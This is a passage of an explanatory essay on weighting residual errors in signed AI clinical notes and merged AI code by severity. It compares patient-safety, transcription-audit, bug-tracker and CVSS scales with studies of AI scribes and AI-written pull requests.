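# Weighting the errors that remain in accepted AI outputs by their severity

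## Severity scales from clinical documentation and patient safety

When someone signs, sends or merges an AI draft, the accepted output may still contain errors. One may be a misspelling and another a wrong dose, so a plain count of errors is a poor guide to the harm they could do. Researchers can instead grade each error by the severity of its consequences and give the more severe ones more weight. Doing so can change the verdict on overreliance, which means accepting AI content that the user should have corrected or rejected.

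The severity scales that researchers now apply to AI-written notes come from two ways hospitals graded errors long before AI drafted their notes. Patient-safety staff graded incidents by what had happened to the patient, while auditors of medical transcription graded mistakes in the typed record by what might result from them. The auditors' method is better suited to residual errors, which are those still in the note when the clinician signs it, because someone usually has to grade them before anyone has acted on the note.

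### Three scales for harm to patients

The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) sorts medication errors into nine categories. In the current index (NCC MERP, 2022), these range from only a hazard to a death.

| Category | What happened | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could lead to an error | No error |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
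| C | An error that reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | An error that reached the patient and called for monitoring to rule out harm, or for intervention to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | Need for intervention to sustain life, such as resuscitation | Error, harm |
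| I | Death | Error, death |

The letters only rank errors by severity. In a statement on the latest revision, NCC MERP (2022) describes a circular chart with an equal slice for every category, so the index doesn't specify how much worse an F is than a C. The order itself is debatable near the top, because a patient whom staff resuscitate and who then recovers fully belongs in H, above a patient with permanent damage in G. The index also counts every omission as having reached the patient, presumably because someone who missed a dose has already gone without it.

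The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, has a shorter scale in its Common Formats, a standard set of definitions and forms for reporting safety problems in hospitals, nursing homes and pharmacies. The scale's wording is in *LL2819-2*, an answer list in LOINC, a catalogue of codes for health data. The World Health Organization published a similar scale in *The International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009).

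| Level | AHRQ Harm Scale | WHO degree of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The event reached the patient, with no evident harm | No symptoms and no need for treatment |
| Mild | Minimal symptoms or loss of function, or only extra treatment, monitoring or days in hospital | Mild symptoms, minimal or short-term loss of function, little or no intervention |
| Moderate | Injury that impairs function or quality of life, short of severe | Symptoms that need intervention, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm |
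| Severe | Injury that interferes significantly with function or quality of life | Need for life-saving or major intervention, shortened life expectancy, or major lasting harm |
| Death | The patient is dead at the time of assessment | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward |

A longer hospital stay is mild harm on AHRQ's scale and moderate harm on WHO's, so the two are not interchangeable. AHRQ's top level requires only that the patient has died, whereas WHO's requires a judgement about cause. AHRQ also allows the answer "unknown". WHO conceded that in principle it would be better to record the nature, severity and duration of harm separately, but it combined them because people who grade harm combine them when judging it.

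All three scales suit events whose outcomes are already known. AHRQ (2024) extends the Common Formats to near misses and unsafe conditions, but the harm level describes an outcome. According to National Quality Forum (2019), someone with direct knowledge of the incident provides it. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, illustrate WHO's terms with a blood transfusion. If staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the infusion starts, that is a near miss. If the blood is infused and happens to be compatible, that is a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of a reaction, that is a harmful incident.

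The staff made much the same mistake each time, and the grades differed only because of luck. This is a serious drawback when grading notes. If a physician signs a note with a tenfold overdose in it and a pharmacist happens to catch it, grading by outcome puts the error in category B, among the harmless ones. Researchers who grade AI notes have therefore mostly switched to potential harm, meaning the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it.

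### Error classes in transcription audits

Auditors of typed medical records had already made that switch. Their current guide is AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a toolkit from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity, which represents transcriptionists, scribes and others who produce medical records. It has three classes:

- A critical error costs three points. It endangers the patient, alters care, makes coding or billing inaccurate, breaches HIPAA (the US health privacy law) or another regulation, or affects a legal outcome.
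- A noncritical error costs one point. It damages the integrity of the document but leaves the intended meaning and the patient's care alone.
- A minor error costs half a point, a quarter or nothing. It affects neither care nor the integrity of the document.

An error's class depends on its consequence and hardly at all on its form. Among sound-alikes, "gate" for "gait" is noncritical, while "there" for "their" is minor. Garbled text from speech recognition is noncritical if it is only garbled, but critical if it turns "HIE" into "HIV". Other critical examples in the toolkit include milligrams for micrograms, Xanax for Zantac, right for left, and an examination that records normal strength in a patient whose history reports weakness. The Joint Commission's *Quick Safety Issue 12* (2015), a bulletin from the body that accredits US hospitals, reprints some critical examples from an earlier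 edition of the toolkit. In one, a transcriptionist heard "cardiomyopathy and age" and typed "cardiomyopathy and AIDS". In another, 40 mg of the diuretic Lasix became 400 mg.

Definitions of a critical error differ on whether the harm is actual or potential. The toolkit formally defines it as one that "adversely impacts" safety, while AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review* (2025), a sample policy for hospitals, says that it "has the potential to" do so. The sample policy better matches what auditors can know, since they compare a document with a recording or a chart and seldom learn what happened to the patient.

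AHDI recommends a pass mark of 98 out of 100. The simplest scoring method subtracts error points from 100, and a single critical error fails the document. AHDI also describes a method that divides the points by the number of lines, so an error of the same severity counts for less in a longer document. Under this method, one critical error in 200 lines lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the document passes.

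A simpler scale for errors of any kind has three levels. A cosmetic error affects only appearance, a functional error stops the output from serving its purpose, and a harmful error can injure someone or cause serious loss. AHDI's classes only partly match this scale. Its minor errors are cosmetic, and its critical class includes all harmful errors. But the critical class also includes errors that stop a note from serving its purpose, for instance because the hospital can no longer bill from it correctly. AHDI has no class in between for functional errors, because its noncritical errors leave the meaning intact.

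### Dictated notes, before and after signature

Hospitals used speech recognition to produce drafts well before large language models (LLMs). The research on those drafts is useful because some of it tracked errors through to the signed record.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US health care organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it. Two practising physicians then marked an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the interpretation of the note and so affect the patient's care, either directly through treatment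 or indirectly through billing errors or litigation. On a subset of notes, the two physicians agreed on 85.7% of these judgements before discussion.

The raw text contained 8,161 errors, the transcriptionists' versions 461 and the signed notes 328. Clinically significant errors fell from 468 to 41 to 21, and 17 of the 217 signed notes (7.8%) still had at least one.

These counts give a rough miss rate for each reviewer, meaning the share of errors that remain after review. Transcriptionists left about 6% of all errors and about 9% of the clinically significant ones. Physicians left 71% of the errors that reached them, but only 51% of the clinically significant ones. The gap was wider in the discharge summaries, where 163 of 195 errors remained after the physician's review, compared with 6 of the 13 significant ones. Physicians look considerably better, though far from good, when only clinically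 significant errors are counted, while their rate for all errors looks like careless signing. The numbers are small, and they are net counts, so any new error a reviewer introduced offsets one the reviewer removed.

Some physicians plainly signed notes without reading them. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out with a row of question marks, for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes with the marks still there, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass". In one example, the software's draft left the words "as needed" out of an oxycodone prescription, and they were still missing from the signed note.

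Zhou and colleagues cite an older comparison of breast-imaging reports by Basma and colleagues. Before adjustment for other differences, 23% of the reports made with speech recognition had a major error, against 4% of those dictated conventionally. These figures don't apply to today's AI notes, because speech recognition errors often look wrong on the page, as with "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", while an LLM writes an invented instruction in the same fluent prose as the rest of the note. The design of Zhou and colleagues' 2018 study does still apply, with severity judged by comparing the signed note with a recording.

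### The scales adapted to AI notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to review and sign. The simplest severity scale for such drafts has two levels. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. It applies this scale to hallucinations, which are statements in the note that the consultation transcript does not support, and to omissions, which are clinically relevant statements in the transcript that are missing from the note.

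The sample was 450 notes from 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, mostly mock primary-care visits. GPT-4, a model now several generations old, wrote nearly all of the notes, and clinicians wrote one set for comparison. Fifty doctors annotated the notes. Two checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, and their figures support this when comparing one hallucination with one omission. But omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), so a hospital that concentrated on hallucinations would be addressing the smaller share of major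 errors.

The overall rates are averages across prompts, including some that the researchers discarded, and do not describe any product in use. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none. Asking the model to first extract a list of facts produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with four under an earlier prompt.

For major errors, the researchers added a finer scale adapted from the certification of medical devices. They combine its five levels of consequence with the likelihood of the error to estimate risk. For a single patient, death or permanent incapacity counts as "major", a severe injury with recovery expected soon as "considerable", a minor injury without quick recovery as "significant", and a minor injury with quick recovery as "minor". The same injury to several patients moves up one level, and several deaths are "catastrophic".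 A note normally concerns one patient, so a single error in it can hardly reach the top level. The scale is therefore better suited to a fault that an AI scribe repeats across many notes than to a single residual error. Two of the researchers scored the clinical impact of the errors, and all of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. It describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at UC Davis Health in California, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts. They looked for accidental inclusions (real information that the scribe misattributed or should have left out), omissions, hallucinations and bias. They graded what they found by the harm it could do if left uncorrected, from 0 for negligible risk to 5 for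 potentially serious and imminent harm.

| Level | Example of an error at this level | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave | Not counted as errors |
| 1 | An irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer | 49 |
| 2 | Electrocardiogram results reported as an echocardiogram | 34 |
| 3 | A false statement that the patient was on methadone | 36 |
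| 4 | A false statement that the patient has diabetes | 16 |
| 5 | A false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin | 7 |

The 23 errors at levels 4 and 5 fell in 19 notes, or 5.3% of the sample. Here too, hallucinations were more often serious than omissions, with 9 of 41 at the top two levels against 7 of 64. But omissions made up most of the serious errors in the GPT-4 notes and did not here. This may be partly because Asgari and colleagues counted every omitted sentence, while the UC Davis survey recorded only one rating per type of error per note.

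The survey had no fixed definitions for the levels between the two ends of the scale, and some of the example ratings look inconsistent. An unsupported history of osteoporosis got a 3, while an unsupported diagnosis of diabetes got a 4. A wrong dose in the treatment plan also got a 4, which is lower than the rating for the metformin instruction. These may be sensible judgements about particular patients. Taylor and colleagues say that the ratings were subjective and that other hospitals would need to calibrate the scale locally.

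*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) borrowed most directly from the patient-safety scales. It reworded the AHRQ Harm Scale to rate potential harm. Two versions of Claude, both since superseded, wrote progress notes from transcripts of five simulated ward rounds. Three physicians compared the notes with a checklist of clinical details and gave each error a harm score. The researchers averaged the three scores and classed an error as having no potential for harm at exactly 0, low potential between 0 and 2, and moderate to fatal potential at 2 or above.

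Almost all the errors were in the lower severity bands. The older model made 6.6 no-harm errors and 25.2 low-harm errors per case, and the newer one made 5.0 and 15.2. The older model also made the only error in the comparison that reached the top band. The average severity per error barely differed between the two, at 0.61 and 0.53, even though the newer model made about a third fewer errors. Because this average describes only the typical error, a hospital can't use it to judge how much potential harm a whole note contains.

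Five invented patients are too few to establish that intensive-care notes are safe, and Verma and colleagues present the work as a pilot. The physicians knew which model had written which note, and two of the three had also developed the prompt. They agreed closely on severity (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on whether a detail was wrong (0.58). Because their severity ratings are averaged, an error that one physician considers moderate and two consider mild is classed as low.

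### From drafts to signed notes

Asgari and colleagues and the intensive-care team graded notes that no clinician had accepted. The UC Davis physicians worked in a real clinic, but they too graded drafts. Ratings of drafts can bound the residual harm but can't measure it. Between none and 5.3% of the evaluated UC Davis notes entered the record with one of the level 4 or 5 errors the physicians flagged, depending on how many of those errors they corrected. The study has no count of errors after signature that would narrow this range.

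The editing figures don't show whether physicians corrected the serious errors. The scribe's vendor supplied note-level data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited. Every unedited note may have been clean, even though their share is higher than the 5.3%, because 68% of the evaluated drafts had no quality concerns. The median note had 9% of its words changed, but a physician can change that many for style and still leave a wrong dose in place. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and much of that variation is probably a matter of taste. Taylor and colleagues do not report whether the notes with serious errors were among those the physicians edited.

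A more serious problem with using these ratings as an upper limit is that they exclude errors the physicians overlooked, which are the ones most likely to survive. Each physician judged notes from their own visits, usually on the same day. The physicians knew best what the patient had said and what they wanted in the note, and omissions are hard to judge without that knowledge. But a physician who flags an error in a survey has noticed it and will probably fix it before signing. The 5.3% is therefore an upper limit only for errors that the physicians recognised. The participants were also volunteers and early adopters, most of whom evaluated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

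Independent annotators who work from a transcript, as in the GPT-4 study, avoid the problem of self-review but know nothing else about the patient. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare AI notes with recordings. To identify residual errors, the reviewers would need the signed version as well as the draft. Zhou and colleagues examined both and found 468 clinically significant errors at the draft stage and 21 in the signed version.

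### Consequences other than injury

A wrong note can have consequences other than patient harm. One UC Davis draft included advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave, and the error was rated 0 for severity. Had it stayed in the signed note, the hospital would have had a record of counselling that did not take place, which could matter in a billing audit, and the patient's file would have contained a hint of addiction that an insurer might one day read. In another draft, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. This error was rated 2, and it put one person's psychiatric treatment into another person's record. An auditor using AHDI's classes could reasonably call both errors critical on grounds of billing and privacy.

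The gap comes from how the scales define severity. Asgari and colleagues count an error as major only if it bears on diagnosis or management. AHRQ's levels describe bodily or psychological injury. The lowest UC Davis level refers to risk to the physician and the health system, but nearly all the published examples are clinical. Runciman and colleagues' definition of harm for the WHO classification includes social as well as physical and psychological harm, but the classification's severity levels refer to symptoms and treatment. WHO classes legal trouble and media attention separately, as organisational outcomes. A patient's loss of insurance cover over a false diagnosis fits neither the severity levels nor the organisational outcomes well, because it involves no symptoms and falls on the patient.

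Clinical documentation scales count a wider range of harms. Zhou and colleagues counted errors that could affect billing or litigation as clinically significant, and AHDI lists billing, privacy and legal effects alongside safety. But putting all these errors in one class means that a wrong billing code and a tenfold overdose carry the same three-point deduction. For AI notes, it would be better to follow WHO's practice of separating patient and organisational outcomes, with one severity level for clinical harm and another for financial, legal and privacy consequences. Raters would have to make two judgements about every error, but readers could see which kind of harm the remaining errors could cause.

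## Severity scales from software defects

Software teams usually rate each defect by severity, which is how badly it affects users or the system, and by priority, which is how soon someone should fix it. Only severity describes the consequences of a residual error, but the severity labels in bug trackers often reflect scheduling as well. Security teams have a stricter method, which computes severity from the answers to a fixed set of questions about a flaw.

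### Mozilla's four levels

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, grades defects from S1 to S4. The definitions below come from *BMO/UserGuide/BugFields*, a guide to Mozilla's bug tracker, and the examples from *Defect Severity*, its page for Firefox developers.

| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| S1, catastrophic | "Blocks development/testing", may affect more than a quarter of users, "causes data loss", is a "likely dot release driver", and has "no workaround available" | Add-ons stop working for everyone; web search fails from the address bar; a crash destroys data |
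| S2, serious | "Major functionality/product severely impaired", or a high-impact issue, with no satisfactory workaround | An important message is invisible in the dark theme on one operating system |
| S3, normal | "Blocks non-critical functionality or a work around exists" | Visual artefacts appear around circular images |
| S4, small or trivial | "minor significance, cosmetic issues, low or no impact to users" | None given |

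A dot release is an extra update that Mozilla ships between its scheduled ones. The list of S1 conditions ends in "and", but a bug evidently doesn't have to meet all of them, since a broken search box qualifies without destroying any data.

Mozilla's severity scale combines how much damage a bug does, how many people it affects and whether they can work around it. A workaround can decide the grade, as with one bug that affected several websites whenever Firefox's tracking protection was on, which it is by default. Mozilla rated the bug S2 instead of the more severe S1 because turning the protection off solved the problem. This criterion doesn't transfer well to clinical notes, because a nurse reading a wrong dose has no reason to look for a workaround, whereas a Firefox user can see that a page is broken.

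The grade partly measures a bug's effect on Mozilla. S2 includes bugs that might lead a user to switch browsers and bugs that involve contractual partners.

### The IEEE 1044 classification

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, tried to give the software industry a single vocabulary in its standard 1044-2009, *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (IEEE, 2010). The standard distinguishes a defect, which is a fault in the product, from a failure, which is an event in which the product doesn't do what it should. One defect can cause many failures, and its severity is the highest failure impact it "could (or did) cause".

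IEEE offers five sample levels for defects:

- Blocking: testers have to stop until someone corrects the defect or finds a workaround.
- Critical: the defect unavoidably disrupts essential operations, jeopardises safety and compromises security.
- Major: it affects essential operations, but they can proceed.
- Minor: it disrupts nonessential operations.
- Inconsequential: it has no significant impact on operations.

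Read literally, IEEE's definition of a critical defect requires the defect to disrupt operations, endanger people and breach security all at once. Its definition of a critical failure has "and/or" between disruption and danger, and IEEE presumably meant the same for defects.

Severity is recorded alongside several other attributes. Probability is the chance that the defect will cause further failures, with "high" meaning above 70% and "low" below 40%. Mozilla, by contrast, can raise the severity grade itself based on how many users are affected. Mode records whether something is wrong, missing or extra. Wrong or extra material is an error of commission, and missing material is an error of omission. Effect records the kind of requirement the defect affects, such as security, usability or performance.

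The attributes are mandatory for anyone who follows the standard, but the sample levels are optional. The organisation that develops the software decides how severe a defect is, and users may well disagree. IEEE's examples are not quite consistent with its definition, under which a defect is at least as severe as the worst failure it has caused. In one, a security system's battery ran out because the designers had left out a low-power warning. IEEE grades the failure as critical but the defect as only major.

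IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020, as it does with standards that nobody has revised within ten years. Its definitions remain useful, particularly in how they separate severity from probability and priority.

### Why severity and priority drift together

A defect's severity can differ widely from its priority. A misspelt company name on a home page is trivial but may need fixing within the hour. A crash that destroys data is severe, but the fix may wait for months if the crash happens only on discontinued hardware.

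Mozilla had trouble keeping severity and priority apart. Until 2020, Firefox teams sorted bugs mainly by priority, and the severity field defaulted to "normal", so nobody could easily tell whether a person had chosen that grade. Humphries (2020) explained in an email to developers, *Changes to the Firefox Bug Triage Process*, that using priority alone "conflates severity with scheduling". Mozilla introduced severity levels S1 to S4, left the field blank by default, required a severity for every defect and made priority optional. Priority levels have run from P1, for a fix in the current release cycle, through P3, the backlog, to P5, for bugs that Mozilla doesn't plan to fix but would accept a patch for.

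Recording severity and priority in separate fields hasn't made the two judgements independent. Engineers sensibly consider severity when they set priority, but the definition of severity also refers to scheduling, because it includes the phrase "likely dot release driver", meaning a bug that can't wait for the next planned release. Someone who wants a bug fixed soon therefore has a reason to grade it as more severe.

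Mozilla's procedures strengthen the link between severity and priority. Humphries advised teams that were unsure about a high-severity bug to ask the release managers to track it. Under the current rules in *Triage for Bugzilla*, software automatically sets a tracked bug's priority to P1 or P2, overriding the team's choice. If Mozilla doesn't fix a lower-severity bug (S3 or S4) with a priority of P3 or lower in one version, it assumes it won't fix the bug in the next. For security bugs, Mozilla intends a single severity rating to also guide urgency and priority.

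The same pattern appears in IEEE's examples. Text in the wrong colour is minor and has low priority, while both major defects have high priority. A researcher who takes severity labels from a bug tracker is therefore partly measuring how soon the team wanted each bug fixed. Regrading severity from the bug descriptions, with the priority hidden, would avoid some of this.

### Severity computed from set questions

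The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams, published the current version, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. An analyst answers eleven narrow questions rather than making one overall judgement, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10.

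FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw in a network device that lets an attacker take complete control of the device.

| Input | Question | Possible answers, most severe first | This flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical | Network |
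| Attack complexity | Must the attacker get around security measures? | Low, high | Low |
| Attack requirements | Does success depend on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control? | None, present | None |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high | None |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | None, passive, active | None |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three inputs) | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability does it lose? | High, low, none | High for all three |
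| Impact on subsequent systems (three inputs) | How much do other systems lose? | High, low, none | None for all three |

The formula first sorts the answers into six sets and gives each set a level, with 0 as the most severe:

1. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction all have their most severe answers, so the level is 0.
2. Complexity is low and there are no special requirements, so the level is 0.
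3. The vulnerable system loses both confidentiality and integrity completely, so the level is 0.
4. No other system suffers a high impact, so the level is 2, the mildest.
5. The analyst hasn't said whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The formula assumes that they are, so the level is 0.
6. The analyst hasn't said how much the device's owner needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula assumes a high need for each, so the level is 0.

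Together the levels form the code 000200, which identifies one of 270 groups of comparable flaws. A lookup table gives this group a score of 9.3. The formula then normally subtracts a little from the score of any flaw that is milder than the worst in its group. This flaw is milder only because it does no damage to other systems, while the worst in the group does a little. It subtracts nothing for this difference because the set has no milder level, so the score stays at 9.3.

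FIRST labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or above critical, so this flaw is critical. Experts compared and ranked flaws from the 270 groups, and FIRST then spread the groups over the available scores, so an 8 ranks above a 4 but isn't necessarily twice as bad.

Analysts sometimes score the same flaw differently, but FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the answers used to calculate it. A reader can see which answer produced a surprising score and change that answer. Readers can't do this with a single grade such as S2 or "major".

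### What the base score leaves out

The base score describes a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software might run. FIRST's guide contrasts a device in a high-security government facility with the same device providing public Wi-Fi at a music festival. The vendor can't know which it will be, so the owner is supposed to adjust the answers. The guide does this for the flaw above:

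| Where the device runs | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (base score) | 9.3 | Critical |
| Behind a firewall | 8.7 | High |
| Accessible only from its own console | 8.6 | High |
| Behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system | 7.7 | High |
| The same, and switched on only some of the time | 7.7 | High |

The firewall alone moves the flaw out of the critical band. The set for complexity and requirements has only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the flaw to the milder level, so switching the device off for part of the time makes no difference in the last row. Adjustments can also raise a score, for instance if an organisation gives everyone administrator rights.

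The base score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the vulnerability. It is calculated as if a working exploit exists, although according to the guide only 3% to 5% of published vulnerabilities have a known exploit.

None of the eleven base questions covers injury to people, which is the most important omission for grading harm. A flaw in an infusion pump can therefore have the same base score as one in a ticket machine. If someone could predictably suffer a major injury, the owner can record that danger when adjusting the score. A vendor can also mention safety, but only in a supplementary field that never changes the score.

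Many people see only the base score, the only kind the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". If a vendor discloses no details about a flaw, the database's analysts assume the worst and give it 10.0, so a maximum score can reflect missing information. The scores are also becoming less complete, because NIST, which runs the database, now adds its analysis only to the highest-risk entries, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reported in April. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that with so many disclosures in a year, security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their systems are and what the business stands to lose.

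### Cosmetic, functional and harmful defects

These grades fit a scale of cosmetic, functional and harmful errors only roughly.

| Level | Mozilla | IEEE 1044 | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Most of S4, some of S3 | Inconsequential, some minor | No equivalent |
| Functional | S2, most of S3, and S1 where users lose a feature | Blocking, major, most minor, and critical where only operations suffer | Flaws that only interrupt a service |
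| Harmful | S1 where users lose data | Critical where safety or security suffers | Flaws that expose or corrupt important data, or endanger people |

CVSS has no cosmetic level because a flaw that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability isn't a vulnerability. It also can't grade ordinary bugs, because they don't involve an attacker. A payroll program that underpays everyone by a tenth does serious harm but gets no CVSS score.

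The top severity grades are a poor guide to harm. Mozilla and IEEE both give a very high grade to a defect that stops testing, which holds up the developers but may never reach a user. A defect's appearance is also a poor guide. The invisible message in Firefox's dark theme is only a colour error, but it counts as a functional defect because nobody can read the message.

A more basic difficulty is that a defect's severity can change while the defect stays the same. Suppose an AI agent writes a function that logs dates with the day before the month, but the team's convention is month first. While only the developers read the log, the error is cosmetic. If a billing program later reads its dates from the log, customers pay on the wrong days. In IEEE's example of an error at this early stage, the requirements for a financial system give values in thousands of dollars instead of millions, and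 a reviewer notices before anyone has built on them.

CVSS partly addresses this problem by scoring damage to other systems. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section on flaws in software libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. But the author of a library can't know every program that will use it. For AI-written code, it would make sense to grade a residual error by what depends on the code when it is accepted, record the date, and grade the error again if the code spreads.

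Poor maintainability has no obvious place on the scale. Needlessly complicated or repetitive code may work today and cause trouble only when someone misreads it a year later. IEEE treats maintainability as a type of effect, under "serviceability", and leaves severity as a separate judgement. Counting such code in its own category avoids understating the later trouble, as "cosmetic" would, or implying that something is broken, as "functional" would.

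### Severity in merged AI-written code

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which someone with authority over the project merges or rejects. Merged code is accepted output, like a signed clinical note, although merging doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely.

Few studies appear to grade the defects in merged AI code by severity. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged pull requests that five AI agents wrote to fix bugs in 206 public Python projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote 949 of them. The researchers ran SonarQube, a program that checks code without executing it, on each project before and after the merge, and counted the new issues. SonarQube also assigned the severities, so no person judged the consequences.

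Adding up the five agents' results gives this severity profile (the number at each level) for bugs and for "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain:

| SonarQube severity | Bugs | Code smells |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | 41 | 3 |
| Critical | 0 | 530 |
| Major | 7 | 275 |
| Minor | 0 | 156 |
| Info | 0 | 95 |
| Total | 48 | 1,059 |

SonarQube also flagged 83 security hotspots, or places that need a security check. Of these, 7 were high-risk, 17 medium-risk and 59 low-risk. SonarQube found no confirmed vulnerabilities.

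Cynthia and colleagues conclude that bugs were rare but often severe, and the table supports this, with 41 of the 48 bugs in the top grade. The most common bug, with 23 cases, was a function call with the wrong number of arguments. This functional error is fairly easy to notice because it can stop a Python program when it reaches that line.

The 530 "critical" code smells are much less alarming than they sound. The most common smell was a piece of text repeated in several places instead of stored once. SonarQube rates at least some of these critical, since Claude Code's changes had 22 of them but only 17 smells of any kind rated below critical. A "critical" smell can therefore be mere untidiness. In an audit of medical transcription, a "critical" error can endanger a patient, so pooling the two by label or giving them the same penalty points would produce a meaningless total.

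The totals also depend heavily on a few changes. One pull request from the Cursor agent introduced 233 of the 1,190 issues, about a fifth. Only 190 of the 1,210 pull requests (16%) introduced any issue that SonarQube could detect. But SonarQube can't reliably detect whether code does what its users need, so it would miss a well-organised function that calculates the wrong tax. And because the study covers only merged code, not the drafts that reviewers saw, it can't show what share of errors the reviewers missed.

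Cynthia and colleagues had no matched human-written changes for comparison. Studies comparing AI and human code have mostly used raw model output. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in code from three language models, and more maintainability problems in human code. The defects differed in severity as well as number, but reviewers might remove much of this difference before merging the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) sorted defects by type instead of severity. It found 429,247 defects in human-written Python, more than in ChatGPT's code, but excluding one large group of findings reduced the human total to about 227,000, about the same as ChatGPT's.

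Two studies from 2026 compare merged AI changes with other merged changes, but their main measures count bugs or fixes without grading their severity. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people to compare how often each introduced bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked whether merged changes at one company were soon followed by a bug fix from the same author. Within a week, fixes followed AI-labelled changes 5.3 percentage points more often than they followed other changes, against a base rate of 45.5%. But new features also followed AI-labelled changes 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these authors were just busier. After allowing for that, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points, well within chance.

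The company study could not link fixes to particular files, so it is weak evidence that AI-written changes did not need more repair. It is even weaker evidence about harm, because the number of fixes could stay the same while the bugs changed from misaligned buttons to lost data.

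## Actual harm, possible harm and the chance of being noticed

Raters can use the same severity levels and still grade different things. One may grade the harm an error actually did, another the worst harm it could credibly have done, and a third the expected harm, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Raters can also disagree about whether a hard-to-notice error is more severe than an obvious one with the same consequences.

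### One overdose, three grades

Suppose a physician signs an AI-drafted note that gives a child ten times the intended dose of morphine, and a pharmacist notices the error before anyone gives the drug. To work out the expected harm, suppose also that a death counts as 100 points of harm, that pharmacists catch nine in ten such errors, and that one in twenty of the doses they miss is fatal.

| What the rater grades | Reasoning | Grade |
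|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | The child never received the dose | No harm |
| Worst credible harm | A tenfold dose of morphine can stop a child's breathing | Death |
| Expected harm | 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.5 points out of 100 |

If a wasted afternoon counts as 1 point, the overdose has a lower expected harm than a wrong clinic time that is certain to waste the family's afternoon.

That ranking depends on how often pharmacists catch the error, and published figures vary widely. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 errors in South Korea, of which pharmacists or patients intercepted 88.3%. *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) covers more than 250 tenfold errors at a children's hospital, of which pharmacists intercepted nearly half. More than a third arose when staff gave the drug, too late for a pharmacist to intercept them, so pharmacists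 caught roughly three in four of the rest. Both figures are probably too high because they come from errors that staff reported, which exclude any that nobody noticed.

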